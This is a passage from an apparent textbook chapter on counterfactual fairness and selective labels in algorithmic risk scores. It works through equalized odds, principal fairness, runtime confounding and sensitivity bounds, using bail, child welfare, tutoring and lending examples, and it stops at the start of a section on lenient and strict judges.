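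Counterfactual fairness addresses whether a person's race caused the decision, which error rates cannot settle. But a risk score has a different purpose, because a call screener has to act when a child is in danger, regardless of how much danger the child would have faced if they were of another race.

### Three criteria

Write A for a person's group and, as before, Ŷ = 1 for someone the score flags. Coston and colleagues take three standard criteria and replace the recorded outcome Y with Y(0):

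base-rate parity: Y(0) ⊥ A

predictive parity: Y(0) ⊥ A | Ŷ

equalized odds: Ŷ ⊥ A | Y(0)

In the court example, base-rate parity means that the same share of each group would miss their hearings without help. This is a property of the defendants rather than the score, but some methods for making scores fairer adjust the training data to produce it. Predictive parity means that, among flagged defendants, the same share of each group would miss their hearings without help, and that the same holds among unflagged defendants. Equalized odds means that the true positive rate and the false positive rate are each the same in every group.

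A score can rarely satisfy all of these at once. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) proves that predictive parity conflicts with equal error rates whenever groups have different base rates. The reason is arithmetic. If a group has base rate p and the score has precision v in that group, then

false positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] · [(1 − v)/v] · true positive rate

Suppose 50% of group F and 25% of group G would have the outcome without help, and a score has a precision of 60% and a true positive rate of 60% in both groups. Its false positive rate is then 40% in F and 13% in G. Using Y(0), the outcome without intervention, does not remove this conflict between fairness criteria, so an institution still has to choose one.

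### Equal on the record, unequal in need

In *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021) show what can go wrong when a school district equalizes the odds on recorded outcomes. The district assigns tutors to students who seem likely to fail. Without a tutor, 40% of students in a minority group would fail, compared with 20% in the majority. Tutors already reach 60% of the minority students who need one and 40% of the majority students who do. The strength of tutoring, meaning the share of students who would fail without a tutor but pass with one, is the same in both groups.

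The district builds a score that flags 80% of the students who fail on record and 10% of those who pass, in both groups. It therefore satisfies equalized odds on recorded outcomes. But some of the students who passed did so only because they had a tutor, and the score flags just 10% of them. If o is the share of needy students who had a tutor and s is the strength of tutoring, a fraction o·s of needy students passed on record. Among the students who need a tutor, the score therefore flags

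0.8 · (1 − o·s) + 0.1 · o·s = 0.8 − 0.7 · o · s

This is the counterfactual true positive rate. It falls faster for the minority group, because more of its needy students had tutors.

| Strength of tutoring | Minority (o = 0.6) | Majority (o = 0.4) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| 25% | 69.5% | 73% | 3.5 points |
| 50% | 59% | 66% | 7 points |
| 75% | 48.5% | 59% | 10.5 points |
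| 100% | 38% | 52% | 14 points |

As tutoring becomes more effective, the score misses more students who need help, and the gap between the groups widens. The counterfactual false positive rate stays at 10% in both groups because tutoring never makes anyone fail.

Suppose the district now gives tutors to exactly the students the score flags. Once the strength of tutoring exceeds about 48%, tutors reach a smaller share of needy minority students than before the district had a score. If tutoring always works, that share falls from 60% to 38%, while the share for needy majority students rises from 40% to 52%.

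The calculation assumes that, among students in the same group with the same recorded result, the score is unrelated to whether they needed a tutor. A real score might partly reflect that need through features such as earlier grades, which would make the gap smaller.

### When parity on the record carries over

Two groups with the same recorded rate have the same baseline rate only if past interventions lowered both groups' rates by the same number of percentage points.

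Suppose 20% of defendants in each of two groups missed a hearing. In the first group, nobody had help. In the second, the court helped 75% of defendants and cut their risk from 50% to 10%, so the recorded rate is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%. Without help, 20% of the first group and 50% of the second would have missed a hearing.

For each of the three criteria, Coston and colleagues prove that parity on recorded outcomes implies parity on Y(0) if and only if a balance condition holds. For predictive parity, past interventions must have lowered the outcome rate equally among the flagged members of each group, and equally among the unflagged. The balance condition for equalized odds is harder to put into words, but Coston and colleagues give simpler conditions that together guarantee it. The conditions require the groups to have the same base rate, both on record and without intervention.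 They also require that people with the same flag and the same Y(0) had the same chance of intervention in every group, and that the groups do not differ in how flags, past decisions and outcomes under intervention occur together.

These conditions seldom hold. They fail if officials intervened more often in one group than in another with the same underlying risk, and Coston and colleagues cite research that suggests this happens in child welfare and criminal justice. They also fail if the intervention leaves one group at higher risk than another, even when officials treated everyone alike. The balance condition could still hold if several differences cancelled exactly, but there is no reason to expect that. The theorems compare definitions and do not depend on how Y(0) is estimated, so they apply even when unmeasured confounders exist.

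### A correction that made things worse

Coston and colleagues tested a standard correction on their artificial cases, where group A = 1 received the intervention more often than group A = 0. They started with the counterfactual model, whose scores were equally accurate for both groups when measured against Y(0). They then applied *post-processing*, which alters a finished model's scores, to equalize the odds on recorded outcomes.

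They measured errors with generalised rates, which use the score itself and need no threshold. The generalised false negative rate is the average of 1 − s(X) among people who have the bad outcome, so a score of 0.3 for such a person counts as an error of 0.7. The generalised false positive rate is the average score among people who do not have it.

| | Group A = 1 | Group A = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate on recorded outcomes, before | 0.58 | 0.56 |
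| False negative rate on recorded outcomes, after | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| False negative rate on Y(0), before | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| False negative rate on Y(0), after | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| False positive rate on Y(0), before | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| False positive rate on Y(0), after | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The correction removed a gap of 0.02 in false negative rates measured on recorded outcomes, but created a gap of 0.06 in the rates measured on outcomes without intervention, which are the ones that matter for deciding whom to help. It also raised these rates for both groups. Group A = 0 ended up with the higher rate, although it had already received the intervention less often.

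A second correction, reweighting the training data so that the two groups' recorded rates matched, failed in a similar way. The groups had equal baseline rates, but their recorded rates differed because one group had received more of the intervention. Reweighting made the baseline rates unequal. Coston and colleagues ran both experiments only on artificial data, because the two racial groups in the Allegheny County data already had similar base rates and error rates. The results show that the harm can occur, but they don't measure how common it is.

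### Repairing an existing score

Mishler and colleagues adapted post-processing to equalize the odds on Y(0). Their method takes a score that either flags a person or doesn't, and randomly changes some of the flags. For each group it needs two probabilities: θ₀, the chance of flagging someone the original score did not flag, and θ₁, the chance of keeping an existing flag. The group's new error rates are then

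new false positive rate = θ₀ · (1 − FPR) + θ₁ · FPR

new true positive rate = θ₀ · (1 − TPR) + θ₁ · TPR

where FPR and TPR are the original score's rates, measured on Y(0). With two groups, the analyst has four probabilities to choose. The aim is to minimise the loss, a weighted total of false positives and false negatives, while keeping the gaps between the groups' error rates within limits that the institution sets. Both the loss and the gaps are linear in the four probabilities, so a computer can find the best values with a *linear program*, a standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints.

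The program takes the original score's error rates on Y(0) as inputs, which Mishler and colleagues estimate with the doubly robust method. This estimation requires detailed records of past cases, but it is done only once. Afterwards, computing the repaired score requires only the person's group and the original flag. An agency could therefore repair a commercial product without access to its inner workings.

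In a simulation, Mishler and colleagues began with the most accurate possible score. It misclassified 24% of cases, and between the groups its false positive rates differed by 0.23 and its false negative rates by 0.40. Making both rates equal across the groups raised misclassification to 34%, and looser limits on the differences raised it less. Ten more errors in every hundred cases would matter a good deal to a court or a child welfare agency, although Mishler and colleagues do not regard the decline in accuracy as substantial.

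They also tried the method on COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, using public records on 5,278 people from Broward County, Florida. They counted anyone who left jail within three days of arrest as released, and used reoffending within two years as the outcome. With a limit of 0.05 on each gap, the estimated rates on Y(0) changed as follows:

| | COMPAS | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|
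| False positive rate, Black defendants | 43% | 39% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 24% | 42% |
| False negative rate, Black defendants | 30% | 36% |
| False negative rate, white defendants | 53% | 41% |
| All errors | 36% | 39% |

The repair removed 9% of the high-risk flags from Black defendants and flagged 23% of the white defendants whom COMPAS had called low-risk. It narrowed the gap in false positive rates mostly by wrongly flagging more white defendants and did little for the Black defendants whom COMPAS had wrongly flagged. Exact parity would have raised the error rate to about 40%.

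Mishler and colleagues present this as an illustration and draw no firm conclusions about COMPAS. They adjusted for only sex, age, number of prior crimes and whether the charge was a felony, and judges may have relied on much more.

Mishler and colleagues found another limit in the Allegheny County data, where they trained a score to flag the riskiest 25% of calls. Its error rates already differed little by race, by about 2 percentage points for false positives and 9 for false negatives, and they limited each difference to 1 point. When they gave false negatives more than twice the weight of false positives, the program flagged every call. When they gave false positives more than 1.5 times the weight of false negatives, it flagged almost none. Both solutions satisfy equalized odds, since a score that flags everybody has the same error rates in every group, but neither would help a screener.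 Mishler and colleagues say an agency with no existing score would do better to train a new one with the fairness limits built in.

The repair also raises problems that the loss does not measure. Two defendants with identical records may get different flags by chance, and their odds of being flagged depend explicitly on race. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) note in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that US courts apply heightened scrutiny to government decisions based explicitly on race.

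### Whether error rates should be equal

In 2019, Idaho legislators considered but did not pass a bill to require equal error rates across groups in pretrial scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that such requirements can hurt the groups they are supposed to protect. They define the outcome as what a defendant would do if released, which is Y(0), so their objection applies to counterfactual error rates as well as ordinary ones.

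They start from costs and benefits. If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, a court should detain anyone whose risk is at least 25%. This rule applies the same standard to everyone, but it produces different error rates in groups with different mixes of risk. Suppose a court knows the exact risk of 1,000 defendants from Northside and 1,000 from Southside, and detains everyone whose risk is at least 25%.

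| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a 10% risk | 500 | 900 |
| Defendants with a 40% risk | 500 | 100 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 7% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 31% |

The false positive rate is almost six times as high in Northside, although the court treats any two people with the same risk identically. To equalize the rates, it would have to release some Northside defendants with a 40% risk or detain some Southside defendants with a 10% risk. Economists call this problem *infra-marginality*. Whether the court applies one standard depends on how it treats people at the margin, close to the threshold, but an error rate also averages over people far from the threshold.

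Using the Broward County data and a 25% threshold, Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that the optimal way to equalize false positive rates would be to use thresholds of 17% and 31%. One sentence in the paper assigns the 17% threshold to Black defendants, but the argument requires 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants, because Black defendants have the higher false positive rate under a common threshold. White defendants would then face too strict a standard, and Black communities would suffer more crime if defendants' victims mostly come from their own communities.

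An institution can also lower a false positive rate without treating anyone better. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine police starting to arrest people for minor drug offences. If the police arrested another 750 Northside residents, none of whom would commit a violent crime, and the court released them all, Northside's false positive rate would halve to 20%. Making predictions worse can have the same effect. In the Broward data, the rates became equal when Corbett-Davies and Goel discarded so much information about Black defendants that the AUC for them fell from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

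Nilforoshan and colleagues turned the objection into a theorem. They consider people who agree on how to rank candidates within each group but disagree about how much weight to give diversity. They prove that, for almost every possible population, if a policy satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, there is another policy within the institution's capacity that all these people would prefer. In their simulated college, the other policy produced both more graduates and a more diverse class. The reason is that a sensible policy uses one threshold per group. Equalizing admission rates among the students who would graduate ties the groups' thresholds together, and the number of places then fixes them all. Admission rates among the students who would not graduate therefore match only by coincidence. The general theorem does not cover counterfactual predictive parity, though that criterion fails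 in their college example too.

The theorem shows that a better policy exists but not how much better it is, and it applies to exact parity. In the later five-author version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues say that the spirit of their critique also covers approximate parity. But the loss in accuracy depends on how tightly disparities are limited, and in the COMPAS example it was three extra errors per hundred cases.

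Defenders of equal error rates can also object that the threshold rule applies one standard only if the estimated risks are right. If police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same behaviour, a score trained on arrests overstates Black defendants' risk, and a common threshold is stricter for them. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this problem but recommend a better outcome measure, such as arrests for violent crime. Where no better measure exists, parity may be a useful substitute. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) finds, in a model of lending, that parity requirements help a disadvantaged group in more situations when the lender systematically underestimates that group's scores.

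The threshold rule also treats people's risks as fixed. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) points out that unequal error rates in hiring can affect who applies for a job and who invests in the skills for it. If an employer often overlooks qualified members of one group, people in that group have less reason to become qualified, which could widen the difference in base rates that seemed to justify the unequal error rates.

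Mishler and colleagues defend equalized odds by arguing that a system has a discriminatory disparate impact if people with the same Y(0) are more likely to face intervention in one group than in another. A Northside defendant who would commit no crime if released has a 40% chance of detention, compared with 7% for a Southside defendant who would also commit none. The Northside defendant might reasonably object. Corbett-Davies and Goel could answer that the court cannot distinguish this defendant from the others with a 40% risk.

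A score with equal odds leads to equal treatment in this sense only if any other information officials use alongside it is unrelated to the score and to group among people with the same Y(0). *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) cites an online experiment by Green and Chen in which participants were more likely to raise the estimated risk when the defendant was Black. Giving participants a score with equal error rates would not have prevented this difference.

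The objection is stronger against requiring equal error rates than against treating a gap in them as a warning. A gap in counterfactual error rates may come from a biased outcome measure or from features that are less informative for one group, which an analyst can investigate and perhaps fix. It may also come from real differences in risk, in which case forcing the rates to be equal will usually do more harm than good. A gap in error rates on recorded outcomes is harder to interpret, because it may reflect only whom the institution helped in the past.

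### Taking both potential outcomes into account

The criteria above group people by Y(0) alone. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, object that people with the same Y(0) may respond differently to the intervention. They group people by both potential outcomes, so each group is a *principal stratum*. For a judge deciding whether to detain someone, with a new crime as the bad outcome, there are four:

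| Stratum | If released, Y(0) | If detained, Y(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No crime | No crime |
| Preventable | Crime | No crime |
| Dangerous | Crime | Crime |
| Backlash | No crime | Crime |

Decisions satisfy *principal fairness* if, within each stratum, people of every race have the same chance of detention:

D ⊥ A | Y(0), Y(1)

Decisions can satisfy principal fairness and still violate counterfactual equalized odds. In Imai and Jiang's example, a judge detains 80% of dangerous people and 50% of preventable people in both groups. The first group has 150 dangerous and 140 preventable people, so the judge detains 190 of the 290 who would commit a crime if released, or 66%. The second has 100 dangerous and 160 preventable people, so the judge detains 160 of 260, or 62%. The rates differ only because dangerous people make up a larger share of those who would commit a crime if released in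 the first group.

If nobody could commit a crime while detained, the dangerous and backlash strata would be empty and the two criteria would coincide. Imai and Jiang report that some defendants in their data committed new crimes despite a decision to detain them. The difference between the criteria is likely to matter more for loans or college places, where a wide range of outcomes is possible after either decision.

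An analyst can't observe which stratum a person belongs to, but can estimate the size of each stratum by assuming exchangeability for both potential outcomes and *monotonicity*, which means that the intervention never causes the bad outcome. In group F of the court example, 50% would miss a hearing without help and 10% would miss it with help. Under monotonicity, 10% would miss it either way, 40% only without help, and 50% would attend either way. For group G, the shares are 5%, 20% and 75%. With these shares and the court's records, the analyst can work out how often each stratum received help. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) uses principal strata to examine whether giving judges a Public Safety Assessment score makes their decisions fairer.

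Principal fairness requires judges to be consistent across groups, but not to make good use of detention. The judge in Imai and Jiang's example detains dangerous people most often, even though detaining them does not prevent their crimes. Principal fairness permits this as long as the rate is the same across groups. The theorem of Nilforoshan and colleagues also applies to principal fairness, so enforcing it exactly will almost always rule out policies that everyone whose preferences they consider would prefer.

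## When the reasons for past decisions were not recorded

A counterfactual model for bail learns from the defendants whom judges released. It treats detained defendants with the same recorded features as equally risky, but a judge may have had good reason to think otherwise. Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files. In court, 700 of them seem reliable and 300 do not, and the judge releases only the 700. If 20% of those 700 commit a new offence, the model gives everyone with such a file a baseline risk of 20%. Suppose half of the other 300 would have offended if released. The true baseline risk is then 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 50% = 29%.

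The defendants' manner in court is an unmeasured confounder, because it guided the judge's decision and also indicated risk. With D = 1 for detention, the model's error is

E[Y(0)|X] − E[Y|X, D = 0] = π(X) · (E[Y(0)|X, D = 1] − E[Y(0)|X, D = 0])

Here the error is 0.3 × 30 = 9 percentage points. If a court released everyone with a predicted risk below 25%, it would release all 1,000, and 290 would offend instead of 140.

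If someone recorded how past defendants seemed at their hearings, an analyst can use those notes to correct the model, even if the court needs the score before a hearing begins. Without such notes, the analyst can only work out how wrong the model might be.

### Reasons in the files but not in the score

In *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020) study models trained on data that include every confounder but used when some of those confounders are unavailable. They call this *runtime confounding*, where runtime is when someone uses the score. For example, a child welfare office may record its calls but have no software that can analyse speech while the screener is deciding. An agency may be barred from using race in a score, even though race influenced its past decisions. A university that wants a simple model may leave out what students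 told their advisers.

As before, V stands for the features the user has. Z stands for the confounders that appear only in the training data. Exchangeability holds given both V and Z but fails given V alone.

To see how this affects a model, suppose the judge had also released 100 of the 300 defendants who seemed unreliable, chosen without regard to their risk, and that 50 of them offended. (If the judge had released none of them, positivity would fail, and even the clerk's notes would not reveal their risk.) Now 190 of 800 released defendants offend, so a model trained on the released defendants without Z estimates 23.75%, still well below 29%. Its bias is

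Σ E[Y(0)|V, Z = z] · [P(Z = z|V, D = 0) − P(Z = z|V)]

where the sum runs over the possible values of Z. People who seemed reliable make up 87.5% of the released but only 70% of all defendants, so the bias is 20% × 0.175 − 50% × 0.175 = −5.25 points. Guessing each defendant's manner from the rest of the file would not help, because the guess would contain no information beyond V.

The simpler of the two corrections that Coston and colleagues propose uses two stages to average over the features the user lacks, as described earlier:

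1. Fit a model of the outcome to the baseline cases, using both V and Z.
2. Use it to predict the baseline risk of every past case, whatever the decision was, then fit a second model to those predictions using V alone.

The court needs only the second model to assess a new defendant. In the example, the first model estimates 20% for defendants who seemed reliable and 50% for the others. The second model averages these estimates over all 1,000 people to get 29%.

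The doubly robust version replaces the first model's predictions with the corrected values φ from the accuracy tests, computed with V and Z. Suppose the first model wrongly predicted a 30% risk for the defendants who seemed unreliable. The simple version would then give an overall estimate of 23%. If the propensity model is right, the correction brings that group's risk back to 50% and the overall estimate back to 29%.

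Coston and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data with 500 features, 400 of which were available at runtime. Of the other 100, 20 were confounders. The outcome was a number rather than yes or no, and the table gives the average squared error in predicting its expected value. In the last column, the final model was too simple to fit the true pattern.

| Method | Final model of the right form | Final model too simple |
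|---|---|---|
| Baseline cases only | 16.6 | 35.5 |
| Two-stage | 12.3 | 32.1 |
| Doubly robust | 11.1 | 31.3 |

The advantage depended on the learning method. With random forests, which predicted much less accurately in this simulation, training on the baseline cases alone did best under weak confounding and about as well as the doubly robust method under strong confounding. The forests' own errors were larger than the bias that the correction removed.

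They also used the Allegheny County calls to predict whether a family would be offered services if a screener sent the call for investigation (D = 1). The final model used only administrative records, while the first stage also used race and the allegations made in the call. The estimated squared error was 0.290 for the model trained only on investigated calls, 0.249 for the two-stage model and 0.248 for the doubly robust model. The difference between the last two is too small to show which is better. The correction removed a substantial bias, but the predictions were still not accurate, since giving every family a 50% chance would produce an error of 0.25.

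A predicted average also gives no idea of how far one person's outcome may fall from it. For numerical outcomes, such as days in hospital, Barnatchez, Josey and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding*, construct a range from V alone that should contain the outcome under a stated decision for, say, 90% of new people. They make a prediction, measure how far it missed for past cases that received the decision, and find the distance that would cover 90% of the misses among new people. The past cases have the wrong mix of people, so each gets the weight

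[1 / P(D = 0|V, Z)] · [P(new|V) / P(past|V)]

when the decision is D = 0. The first factor corrects for who received the decision, and the second for differences between the past and new populations. Their main method adds a doubly robust correction to this weighting.

In simulations by Barnatchez and colleagues, intervals that ignored Z missed the 90% target at every sample size, while the weighted and doubly robust intervals came close. On 1,000 artificial datasets based on an education trial, weighting alone worked well and the doubly robust intervals were slightly off target. The intervals that ignored Z were the widest. The 90% is an average over the new population, so outcomes for some kinds of people may fall outside their intervals more often. Barnatchez and colleagues also warn that the method may fail if a confounder is missing from the past data too.

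### Bounds on baseline risk

If nobody recorded how defendants seemed in court, the analyst can still use what the records do contain. The original judge released 70% of the defendants, and 20% of those offended, so

baseline risk = 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × (risk of the detained)

The risk of the detained defendants must lie between 0% and 100%, so the baseline risk lies between 14% and 44%. These *worst-case bounds* assume nothing about how the judge chose whom to detain. To narrow them, the analyst has to assume a limit on how much the detained could differ from the released.

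| Assumed risk of the detained, relative to the released | Risk of the detained | Baseline risk |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0–100% | 14–44% |
| One to three times as high | 20–60% | 20–32% |
| One to two times as high | 20–40% | 20–26% |
| The same | 20% | 20% |

In the example, the detained defendants were 2.5 times as risky as the released ones, so the true baseline risk of 29% lies inside the first two ranges and outside the third. A range based on too strict an assumption can mislead in the same way as a single figure.

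More cases of the same kind would not narrow any of these ranges. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows this in a simulation that bounds a model's average error on its worst predictions. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 reduced the width of the estimated range from 0.614 to 0.147, but even with unlimited data the width would still have been 0.095 because of the missing outcomes.

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, by Ashesh Rambachan, Amanda Coston and Edward Kennedy, brings many such assumptions into one framework. It defines a *confounding function*, the difference in baseline risk between people who received the intervention and people who did not:

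δ(X) = E[Y(0)|X, D = 1] − E[Y(0)|X, D = 0]

Baseline risk is then E[Y|X, D = 0] + π(X) · δ(X). The analyst chooses a lower and an upper *bounding function* for δ(X), which can both vary with the features. Setting both to zero is equivalent to assuming exchangeability. In the example, the worst-case bounds on δ(X) are −20 and +80 points, and the assumption of one to two times the risk gives bounds of 0 and +20 points.

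Many older methods instead assume a limit on how strongly an unmeasured factor could have affected the past *decision*. Rambachan and colleagues consider such limits hard to judge when one person, or several people in turn, made the decision. They show how to translate these limits into their framework, so an analyst can start from whichever assumption is easier to defend.

An analyst who lets the risk double has to cap the result at 100% for a group whose released members already offend at a rate of 60%. Mansouri avoids this by limiting the odds instead. A risk of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. If the odds for detained defendants can be anywhere from half to twice that, their risk lies between 11% and 33%, and the baseline risk between 17% and 24%. A factor of two in the odds gives a different range from the factor of two in the table, so a report should specify which scale it uses.

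### Bounds from proxies and instruments

Other data can sometimes supply the limits. A *proxy outcome* is a related result that the institution observes for everyone. A bank cannot see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid its loan, but it may see whether the applicant defaulted on a credit card. Rambachan and colleagues assume that, among people with the same features, the proxy matches the true outcome equally often for accepted and rejected applicants. If it matches with probability c, and a share p of rejected applicants defaulted on their cards, their risk on the loan lies between

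1 − c − p and 1 − c + p

provided that p is no greater than c and c + p is no greater than 1. With a match rate of 85% and a card default rate of 10%, the range is 5% to 25%. The assumption would fail if, for example, rejected applicants protected their cards more carefully because they had no other credit.

An *instrument* is something that changes the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. For example, a hospital learns whether a patient has had a heart attack only if a doctor orders a test. Suppose that on weekdays doctors test 70% of patients with certain features and confirm heart attacks in 14% of all such patients. The true rate then lies between 14% and 44%. At weekends they test 90% and confirm heart attacks in 16%, which puts the rate between 16% and 26%. If patients who arrive on different days are equally likely to have had a heart attack, the day of arrival is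 an instrument, and the true rate must lie in both ranges, which means between 16% and 26%. The calculation is invalid if people with mild symptoms wait until Monday. In courts that assign cases to judges at random, the assigned judge is a stronger instrument.

### Bounds on accuracy

The missing outcomes also leave a score's accuracy uncertain. Suppose a score divides the 1,000 defendants as follows:

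| | Released | Offended after release | Detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 80 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 60 | 200 |

Among released defendants, the score flagged 80 of the 140 who offended, a true positive rate of 57%. If we assume nothing about what the detained defendants would have done if released, the rate for all defendants could be anywhere from 24% to 75%. It is lowest if all the unflagged detained defendants would have offended and none of the flagged ones would have, and highest in the opposite case.

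If detained defendants are one to two times as risky as released defendants with the same flag, between 40 and 80 of the flagged detainees would have offended, and between 24 and 48 of the unflagged ones. The share of would-be offenders who were flagged is then at least (80 + 40)/(80 + 40 + 60 + 48) = 53% and at most (80 + 80)/(80 + 80 + 60 + 24) = 66%. Because the missing outcomes appear in both the numerator and the denominator, setting everyone's risk as high or as low as possible does not give these bounds. Rambachan and colleagues show how to find them with a linear program. For measures such as squared error and calibration, the bounds are simple averages, and the analyst can estimate them with the doubly robust corrections described earlier.

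### Loans at an Australian bank

Rambachan and colleagues applied the framework to 372,346 applications for personal loans at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. An application could end without a loan because the bank refused it or the applicant declined the terms. An applicant with a better offer elsewhere might well decline, and the bank's records would not show that reason.

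They assumed that, among applicants with the same recorded features, those without a loan were between one and Γ times as likely to default as those with one. They then built a cautious score from the upper bound on each applicant's risk and compared it with a benchmark trained only on funded loans. With Γ = 2, the upper bound is the benchmark risk multiplied by 1 + π(X), where π(X) is the chance of not getting a loan. An applicant with a benchmark risk of 2% and a 90% chance of not getting a loan has an upper bound of 3.8%. Another with a benchmark risk of 2.5% and a 10% chance of not getting a loan has an upper bound of only 2.75%, so the cautious score reverses their ranking.

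If the bank lent only to the least risky third of applicants, switching to the cautious score would change the decision on 10.1% of all applications. Of the applications in the fifth decile of the benchmark's risk ranking, 18.7% moved to the top three or bottom three deciles. The upper bound is cautious for the lender. Estimated risk rises most for the kinds of applicants who seldom got loans in the past, although the bank has the least evidence about them.

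They also tested a benchmark score under different assumptions about unmeasured confounding. With Γ = 1 (no unmeasured confounding), its squared error was 0.143. With Γ = 2, the error could lie between 0.138 and 0.182. These errors are surprisingly high for loans with a 2% default rate, since predicting 2% for every loan would give an error of about 0.02. The comparisons are therefore more informative than the errors themselves. The AUC was 0.637 with Γ = 1 and could lie between 0.575 and 0.705 with Γ = 1.5.

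With Γ = 1, the squared error was 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for the rest. Rambachan and colleagues tested how robust this difference was by raising Γ until the two groups' ranges overlapped, which happened at 1.69. This is the *breakdown* value, the amount of confounding at which the data no longer support a conclusion. With less confounding than this, the score has a larger error for poorer applicants whatever the missing outcomes are, but with more, the errors might be equal. The AUC was almost the same for both income groups even with Γ = 1.

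The bail example also has a breakdown value. If the detained are Γ times as risky as the released, the baseline risk is 14% + 6% × Γ, which reaches 25% when Γ is about 1.83. To decide whether to release people with this file, a court with a 25% threshold therefore only needs to know whether Γ is below 1.83. The records don't show this, but someone who knows how the judge made decisions may have a view.

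### Whether bounds are too wide to use

A judge with a threshold of 25% cannot act on a range of 14% to 44%, because the threshold falls inside it. The model's estimate of 20% would let the judge decide, but it depends on the assumption that the judge's impressions had nothing to do with risk. If that assumption is implausible, reporting the estimate without the range does not make it more reliable.

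An institution can still adopt a rule for acting on a range. Rambachan and colleagues derive one that chooses the decision with the better worst case. It compares the usual threshold with a weighted average of the upper and lower bounds, with weights that depend on the stakes of each decision. With equal weights, a range of 20% to 26% averages to 23%, so the court would release the person, while a range of 14% to 44% averages to 29%, so it would detain them. The rule always produces a decision, but here the decision still depends on the assumption about detained people.

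It can be possible to tell which of two scores makes fewer errors even when the risk itself can't be estimated precisely. Suppose a court releases 90% of people with certain features, and 5% of those released offend. The baseline risk for the whole group must then lie between 4.5% and 14.5%. A score that flags everyone in the group is therefore wrong more often than one that flags no one, whatever the detained people would have done. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, develop a general test based on such comparisons. In some cases, the test shows that an alternative to a given algorithm would make fewer errors for both of two groups, without widening the gap in how often they are flagged, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

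To measure what an analyst gains and loses by using bounds, Mansouri took loans with known outcomes from LendingClub, an American lender, and hid about 55% of the outcomes in a way that depended on whether the borrower had defaulted. Mansouri then compared three models on their worst predictions. An analyst who assumed no unmeasured confounding would have ranked all 120 pairs and got 16 wrong. In the 60 pairs for the worst 5% of predictions, an analyst using bounds with the correct limit on the odds would have ranked 37 correctly and left 23 undecided. But Mansouri knew the correct limit, 3, from having hidden the outcomes. When the assumed limit was below 2, the estimated ranges never contained the true value.

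Simulations in *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) gave similar results. As confounding grew stronger, treatment rules based on the assumption of no confounding became much less accurate, and one fell to about 57% agreement with the best choices. Rules based on bounds from a valid instrument lost less accuracy, although the bounds widened.

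These results support reporting a range, together with the breakdown value for the decision at hand, but they do not establish which limit to choose. Choosing a factor of two because it gives a usefully narrow range also hides an assumption, so the limit needs a justification from outside the records.

Sometimes the institution can recover some of the missing information. Arrest affidavits, for example, may record part of what a judge saw, and a hospital may be able to trace patients who went elsewhere for later care. To decide which outcomes to trace first, Mansouri ranks cases by how much each would narrow the range per unit of cost. In the LendingClub experiment, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity, compared with 16% when cases were chosen at random.

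*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) concerns people in hospital after a cardiac arrest, some of whose chances of recovery never become known. It uses ordinary measures of accuracy where the outcome is certain, and experts' guesses about what would have happened where it is not. Those guesses are some evidence, but the experts may share the beliefs that led the treating doctors to their decisions. What detained defendants would have done if released is also unknown.

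## Pretrial release: estimating what detained defendants would have done

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides where the defendant will wait for trial. Liu, Raji and colleagues list the options: release without conditions, release with conditions such as supervision, money bail, and detention. Bail is money the defendant forfeits by failing to return to court. Defendants who can't raise it stay in jail, even if others with the same $1,000 bail go free. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) reports that people who cannot pay make up about a third of those in pretrial detention. More than two-thirds of people in US jails are awaiting trial and legally innocent.

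Because of that presumption of innocence, a judge should detain only the defendants most likely to miss court or commit a crime if released. States weigh these two outcomes differently. Most of the research described here took place in New York City, where *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) describes the decision as a prediction of whether the defendant would fail to appear in court if released. Rambachan and Ludwig expect this prediction to be hard even for experienced judges, because people are generally poor at reasoning about probabilities.

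Here D = 1 means the defendant stays in jail, either because detention was ordered or because they could not pay bail, and the bad outcome is a missed hearing.

Jailed defendants almost always appear in court. In the 90,732 Pennsylvania cases that Steging and Zbiegień studied, only 0.01% of defendants who were denied bail failed to appear, typically because they had escaped or died. Their attendance gives no information about what they would have done if released. Since judges try to jail the riskiest people, this information is missing mostly for the defendants they believe pose the highest risk.

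*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the standard corrections for an unrepresentative sample often cannot fill in the missing outcomes of detained defendants, even when every reason for detention is recorded. If the law bars release on a certain charge, for example, there are no released defendants with that charge to learn from, so positivity fails.

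### Lenient and strict judges

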